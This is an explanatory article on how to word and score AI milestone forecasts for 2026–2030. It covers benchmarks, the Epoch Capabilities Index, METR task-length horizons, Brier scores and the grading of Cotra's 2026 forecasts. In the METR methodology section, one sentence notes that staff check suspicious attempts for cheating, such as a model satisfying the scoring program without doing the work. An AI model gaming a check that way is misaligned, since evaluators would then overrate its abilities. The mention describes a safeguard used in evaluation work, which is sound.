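# AI milestones for 2026 to 2030 and how to tell whether they are being met

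## What makes a prediction about AI checkable

An AI milestone is a level of AI capability or use that someone predicts for a given date. Forecasters, AI companies and their critics have named many for 2026 to 2030. Some concern what AI can do, such as finishing very long programming tasks or solving a famous problem in mathematics. Others concern revenue, jobs or economic growth. Governments and investors plan around these predictions, but people often cannot agree afterwards whether one came true, usually because of how it was worded.

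A capability milestone concerns what a system can do when tested, while a deployment milestone concerns how much people use it, pay for it or rely on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, divides the path from capability to wider effects into three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then businesses work it into products and routines. Productivity, jobs or national security measurably change only after that.

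A technology's economic effects can come long after its first use. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, largely because owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors to benefit from them. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), but reorganising a firm around a chatbot takes much longer than trying one. So a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

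### The parts of a checkable prediction

A prediction that a stranger could check has six parts:

- a measure, meaning the quantity to look at and the conditions for measuring it
- a threshold that the quantity must cross
- a date by which it must do so
- a source that will publish the figure
- a judge who decides doubtful cases, preferably someone with no stake in the answer
- a probability, which states how confident the forecaster is

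The resolution criteria are the written rule for calling the prediction true or false, and they include every part of the prediction except the probability. Before the prediction's date, people watch an indicator, a quantity that someone measures repeatedly as evidence of how close the milestone is.

A prediction about an AI system's test score should specify the software used to run the system. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard test for AI) in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself. The model scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A prediction of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" that leaves out the software could therefore be judged true or false, depending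 on which set-up the tester used.

### One claim, three tests

The claim that "AI will soon do the work of software engineers" can't be checked because it has no date, measure or judge. The three versions below fix this, each with 31 December 2027 as the date and an independent forecasting site as the judge. The probabilities, which are used again later, are invented.

| Criterion | Measure and threshold | Source | Probability |
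|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | An AI system scores at least 90% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line | The benchmark's public results | 80% |
| Named firm | AI completes at least 90% of the software tasks that Anthropic's staff open in the last quarter of 2027, and no person edits the code | A statement by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models | 60% |
| Employment | The United States has at least 20% fewer software developers in work in 2027 than in 2025 | The Bureau of Labor Statistics | 10% |

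The benchmark criterion could be met without the others. OpenAI reported a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Scores on such tests can climb quickly because a computer can check the answers, so developers can train on large numbers of similar problems. Tasks inside a firm, however, involve vague instructions, old code and colleagues who want different things. AI could score above 90% on the test while Anthropic's engineers still rewrote a third of what it produced and no developer lost a job.

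The firm could instead reach its threshold before the benchmark does. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude was writing 80% of its merged code, the code that staff accept into the company's software. But the criterion is a share of tasks, not of code. Coding is only part of an engineer's job, and a shrinking part once AI does most of it. Engineers who no longer type code still decide what to build and check whether it works, so the firm could cross 90% and keep hiring. Meanwhile, the benchmark could stall at 85% because of a handful of very hard or faulty questions. The pool of tasks also changes: once AI handles the easy ones, staff open harder ones, so the share can stay flat while the AI improves.

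The employment criterion could be met without any progress in AI. A recession would be enough, and so would a move of work abroad or staff cuts by executives who expect AI to improve. Even a change in how statisticians classify job titles might satisfy it. The judge would also have to wait until 2028 for the official 2027 figures.

The original sentence is useless as a forecast because each of these criteria is a valid reading of it. If only some are met, the forecaster and a critic can each cite the ones that support their side.

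### Why the easy measure falls first

Forecasters tend to favor benchmarks because they give a clear score. But benchmarks are proxies, and AI systems tend to reach the target score before they achieve what people cared about.

A test that is a good proxy for an ability in people can be a poor one in machines. Chess is the classic example. In the early decades of computing, people wanted to know whether a machine could think, which nobody could measure, and strong chess seemed to require thinking. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions and rating each by formula, but it could do nothing else. The same problem arose with the bar exam in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it. The exam is a fair proxy for legal ability in people because someone who can pass it can usually also remember last week's meeting and knows not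 to invent a precedent. GPT-4 had been trained on a vast amount of text and was unreliable at both.

Two more recent results follow the same pattern. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat the human professional about 40% of the time. By July 2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in under 5% of cases. The later graders were AI systems, so the exact figure is open to some doubt. GDPval doesn't measure whether an AI can do a whole job, such as running a café. In the same months, the company Andon Labs had an AI manage a real one in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and got the electricity connected, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000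 to $2,000.

Milestones such as "the first time an AI does X" have a related weakness, since a stunt can satisfy them. A program called Racter was credited with a book in 1984, but most of it was nonsense that no publisher would have accepted from a human. Milestones based on real work with money at stake avoid both problems, but the data arrive late and are affected by everything else in the economy. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how soon AI would do well on artificial tests and overestimate how soon it would do real work. Many, for example, expected self-driving cars far too soon.

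### Saturation and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, so a threshold on a single 2026 test will probably provide little information by 2030.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this. The index combines scores from many benchmarks, 41 by Epoch AI's count, into a single number for each model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability $C$ and that each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and that the expected score is

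$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to best match the scores it has collected. The units are arbitrary because Epoch fixed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. Only differences between models' ECI values are meaningful. ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score about 25% on it and a model at 150 about 72%.

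The formula also shows why a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Turned around, it becomes

$$C - D = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

so capability follows the odds of a right answer, on a logarithmic scale. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 4% means 1 to 24, which is about double. Going from 10% to 20% takes the odds from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 4, a little more than double. At ARC-AGI's slope the two steps come to 3.4 and 3.9 ECI points. A rise from 50% to 52%, by contrast, is worth only 0.4, and one from 96% to 98% is worth 3.4 again. A model line that improves at a perfectly steady pace will therefore look stuck, then explosive, then stuck again on a chart of raw scores, and people have read both flat stretches as evidence that AI had hit a wall.

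There are two reasons for caution. First, on a test of fifty questions, the step from 2% to 4% is one extra right answer, which may be luck. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* quantifies the same problem at the top of the scale. In its simplified version of Epoch's model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath determines a system's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points. Second, the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumed. A differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but would stretch some steps and shrink others, so the ranking of models is much more reliable than the distances between them.

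Epoch refits the whole ECI as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A prediction about the ECI should therefore specify the date on which the judge will check the score.

### Median, most likely year and interval

Forecasts of when something will happen usually reach the public as a single year, and that year can mean different things. Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster spreads her belief about some milestone like this:

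| | 2025–26 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033–45 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 18% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 24% | 10% |
| Running total | 5% | 23% | 37% | 47% | 55% | 61% | 66% | 90% | 100% |

Her most likely year (the mode) is 2027. Her median, the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%, is 2030. Her 80% interval, which leaves 10% on either side, runs from 2027 to 2045. She could write a story set in 2027 and still think there is a 77% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year. If 2027 passes without it, her median moves to 2032 even if she learns nothing else, because the earlier dates have been ruled out.

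This is roughly what happened with AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI automating AI research that was published in April 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, still considered that the most likely year, although his median had moved to 2028. Another author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Several newspapers overstated the change because they compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with his new median. His median had moved by about two and a half years.

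A scenario also differs from a median forecast in that it combines several specific claims. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people something definite to examine. If a scenario has five details, and each has an 80% chance of coming true given the ones before it, there is a 33% chance that all five will come true.

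A range shows the uncertainty in a forecast better than a single year does. AI Impacts, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends giving two points. In its example, surveyed experts put a 20% chance on full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A median alone would not show that 55-year spread.

### Scoring a probability

Someone who gave a milestone 70% was not simply wrong if it failed to happen. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

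$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which makes a handy baseline. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" and so gives doubled figures.)

If only the benchmark criterion comes true, the earlier forecasts of 80%, 60% and 10% for the three software criteria score 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, an average of 0.14. An enthusiast who had said 95%, 95% and 60% would average 0.42, far worse than the 0.25 for someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time.

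Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%, where lower is better. A score on one question still shows very little, because a poor forecaster can get lucky. Forecasters also need to be compared on the same questions, because anyone can score well on near-certainties.

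### What "AGI" does to a forecast

The most quoted AI forecasts are hard to check because they concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed measure. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions require the abilities of a well-educated adult, the ability to do nearly all AI research, or an economic upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

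The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Both versions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

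That is a gap of 69 years, though the two forecasts should be nearly the same because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain it. Respondents given the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off. Some may also have considered adoption despite the instruction not to, as Sarma and colleagues do in their summary of the survey. The question format also affected the answers. On the all-tasks question, respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

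Comparisons between different groups are less clear, because the people and the dates change along with the definition. In early 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median forecast of about 2033 for AGI, using criteria less demanding than many definitions. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* recounts a view at the early extreme, that of the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models.

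OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the September 2026 press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. He named no test or threshold. AGI had once been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which gave both companies a reason to define it. According to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman said the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A checkable forecast needs a stated standard and a way to decide whether it has been met. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a standard of performance and cost, and uses the majority opinion of the institute's own panel to decide whether AGI has met it. The experts' median forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before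 2100.

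## The length of task that AI can complete

AGI has no agreed measure, so many forecasters follow a narrower one called the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The best models of March 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 the figure was up to 27 hours, and forecasters were extending the trend to predict when AI will complete tasks that take a skilled person a month or a year.

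### How METR measures it

METR starts with a suite of tasks whose results a computer can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of the 170 tasks in the original suite, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. One task that takes about eight hours is to speed up a Python program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it to run on graphics chips (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

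METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half, so a single slow worker affects the result less. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

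Next, METR connects a model to software that lets it run commands and see the results. The model makes about six separate attempts at each task, and each attempt passes or fails. Staff check suspicious attempts for cheating, such as satisfying the scoring program without doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It assumes that a model's chance of success $p$ depends on the task's length $t$ as follows:

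$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

This is the same S-shape as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. For each model, METR finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match its passes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon follows from both:

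$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an $h$ of about 12 hours and a slope of roughly 0.6. Its curve puts its chance of success at 98% for a one-minute task, 80% at 71 minutes, 50% at 12 hours and 33% at 40 hours. The 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so a quoted time horizon is ambiguous without its success rate.

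The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the task would take a person. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the model's chance on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

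### From two seconds to a saturated suite

METR's estimates of the 50% horizon have risen by a factor of nearly 50,000 since 2019:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
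| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models, on a new suite | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The original 2025 analysis found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 onwards. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. Since 2024, it was 89 days on the new suite and 109 on the old one.

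Much of that apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth between them look faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. A prediction about the doubling time therefore has to specify the suite as well as the starting year.

A month later the revised suite was already too easy. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then revised it to 12 after correcting a curve-fitting mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR and had predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by year-end, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

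The interval was so wide because METR can only set an upper limit on a model's horizon if the model fails at the long tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and none was longer than about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. The lengths of the long tasks were also doubtful, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 times were estimates.

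METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimated times fall within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks with the longest listed times tend to be ones whose length was overestimated. A rough correction would cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR can't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

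The formula can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The curve has only one slope, so failures on easy tasks make all of it shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up a month for it. According to the essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour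 tasks could easily cost over a million dollars.

### The November 2026 update

METR published results from a harder suite of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the result as a full working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days. The new suite's tasks are longer, but most of their human times are again estimates, so METR is still unsure how long many of them take people.

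Comparing the new figure with the old ones is risky because they come from different tasks. February's figure of 12 hours could also have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the rise to 27 hours in November, little more than one doubling in nine months, is weak evidence of a sharp slowdown. The 3.6-month doubling time is the better guide to the recent pace.

The update also included tasks that require judgement, where no program can check the answer. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. This is part of AI research, and it involves deciding what is worth measuring as well as writing the code. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this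 task, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results don't give a doubling time because there are only a few such tasks, humans have to grade them, and a rating such as "borderline" has no natural unit. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often cautious about AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that the models fell short.

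Companies' own data also show a gap between test tasks and ordinary work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models do less well on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to estimate 80% horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam then extrapolated from the same models' ECI scores to estimate their horizons on METR's suite, which came out 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

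Those ratios are less certain than the gap itself because they compare company data with an extrapolation, not with horizons that METR measured for those models. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, which could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If a quarter of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Still, an AI that can finish a well-specified 27-hour task half the time may be unreliable on a vague request that would take an employee 20 minutes.

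### Criticisms of the METR graph

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the most detailed case against the measure, based on the original 2025 task suite. Witkin argues, among other things, that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other people or competing agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment doesn't change on its own while the AI works. METR had scored its own tasks for "messiness", and in the 2025 results no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result.

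METR largely accepts the point about realism. It says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. For example, code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a company to use. METR defends the trend by citing its follow-up study of other domains, which found similar exponential growth, though at very different absolute levels. The study is decent evidence that the growth is not limited to one set of programming tasks, but it provides little evidence about work that nobody can score automatically.

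Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training, because about a third of the task families he could check had public solutions that may have been in the training data. METR later tested this on the revised suite, where about 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, nearly all because of a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

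The human times are the weakest part of the method. METR recruited mostly through its staff's professional networks and had roughly three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person, so most people earned more by working slowly. The hired programmers also didn't know the code. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster when they fixed problems in software they maintained. A task that METR lists at five hours could take an engineer who knows the code less than one.

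METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert at work, and advises reading "two hours" as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It has also argued that the trend matters more than the level. If all the times are too long by a factor of ten, correcting them lowers the line on the chart but doesn't change its slope. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. Expert knowledge might save little time on a five-minute task and a lot on a ten-hour one, which would make the true trend shallower.

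*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, including for the tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. Witkin is therefore right to distrust the hours, but the case against the slope remains mostly a possibility, which someone could check by timing better-matched experts.

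The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues mathematically that the steady exponential follows almost automatically from the assumed S-curve. This seems too strong, because the curve converts a gain in accuracy into a gain in hours but doesn't determine how quickly new models become more accurate. The choice of curve does affect the estimates for individual models. For recent ones, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizon.

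### Whether progress has sped up

The old doubling time was seven months and the new one is 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this change is real on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

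The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. (The METR figures were logarithms, so a straight line there means a constant doubling time.)

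WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change with any confidence.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. That suits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever led to success. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. It also could not determine a growth rate, because several accelerating curves fitted each measure about as well as the two lines.

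### When the trend reaches a month and a year

If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a target of $T$ hours after

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{27}\right) \text{ months.}$$

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Counting from METR's report of 20 November 2026, the dates are:

| 50% time horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
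|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The earlier dates are based on the recent pace continuing, which it would have to do for almost two more years to reach the working-year milestone. Developers would have to keep finding gains from reinforcement learning or something equally effective. The later dates are based on progress immediately slowing to its 2019–2025 average, perhaps because companies can no longer increase computing power as fast. Neither column accounts for AI speeding up AI research enough to shorten the doubling time further, an effect that METR has studied separately at Anthropic.

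Both columns treat every doubling as an equal step, which has not always been true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes a human and how hard it is for AI. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so a small improvement could move a model's horizon across that whole range. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes. This somewhat supports the extrapolation, but the data included no task anywhere near 167 hours long.

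The dates depend more on the choice of doubling time than on the starting point. The two dates for the working year are 21 months apart because they use different doubling times. If the true horizon in November 2026 was half as long, every date would be one doubling later, or 3.6 months in the faster column. If the standard were instead an engineer who knows the code and works 5 to 18 times faster than METR's hired programmers, the dates in that column would be about 8 to 15 months later.

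Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also delays the milestones. If the 80% horizon is still a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, it was about 2.7 hours in November 2026. It would reach a working month around September 2028 at the faster pace and in spring 2030 at the slower one. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has forecast the 80% horizon for 2030, so its figure is not comparable with the 50% dates in the table.

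Readers could score the working-month prediction in September 2027 if it were worded as "METR publishes a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours for a public model". However, METR does not test every leading model, and it can publish results well after a model's release. The wording should therefore make clear whether the deadline applies to the model's release or to METR's estimate, and how to score an estimate of 170 hours with an interval from 60 to 900. To narrow such an interval, METR would need many tasks longer than a working month, including some that the best models fail. It would also need people willing to spend more than a month on each task, so that it could measure the tasks' lengths instead of guessing them.

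## Forecasts made a year ahead and how they scored

Forecasts for 2028 or 2030 will take years to grade, but one-year forecasts can be graded much sooner. Enough of them are now on record to show how well people who follow AI closely can predict its progress a year ahead.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They come due on 31 December. For quantities with an existing trend, she gave a median and usually a 60% interval, from the 20th to the 80th percentile.

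| Quantity | Level in January | Median for the end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon that METR has reported | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Highest ECI score | 154 | 169 | Not given |
| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the month's revenue times twelve) | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
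| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | +4.4 | +4 | −10 to +8 |

The time-horizon forecast was the first to look wrong. The long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised that to 24 in case the faster recent pace continued. Then METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, two and a half months after the release of the previous record-holder. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative, and her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. She relied more on the task results behind the 12-hour estimate than on the estimate itself. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

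Cotra also argued that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can usefully share a month-long software project, but not a single bug fix. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some AIs might manage others and finish projects of almost any size. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

So far Cotra's January forecast has held up better than her March correction. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is just above her January median and well inside her range. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, far short of the 100 hours in her correction. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, and the 100 hours was Cotra's guess at what METR would find if it could measure horizons that long. Still, she made the correction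 after a single, very uncertain estimate, and it was probably too high.

Figures in Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) suggest that two of Cotra's other medians were too low. Her median for annualised revenue was $110 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion by July. She had described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold rise, but it is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold rise would have been about $150 billion. Her median for the ECI was 169, which she calculated would go with a score of about 85% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. The best score on those tiers was 94% by September, which suggests that the ECI passed 169 as well.

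Cotra put a 10% chance on near-full automation of AI research and development in 2026. Her test was whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and see its progress on benchmarks slow by less than 25%. Other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does, told her that 10% seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, Cotra decided 10% was about right, because she no longer saw a trend that ruled out such automation. If no company meets the test by 31 December, her score will barely differ from a sceptic's. Her 10% would earn a Brier score of 0.01 and a sceptic's 1% would earn 0.0001, both close to a perfect 0.

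### Ten tasks, checked in August

The January post also listed ten tasks in five areas. Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each of the harder ones. She graded her list as of 13 August in a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
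|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
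| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Arguably done |

Some of these verdicts were easy to reach. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the olympiad in July. Claude Fable finished the game Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours of play. Agents playing Slay the Spire 2 won six of ten runs on the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels up, even with software built specially for the game.

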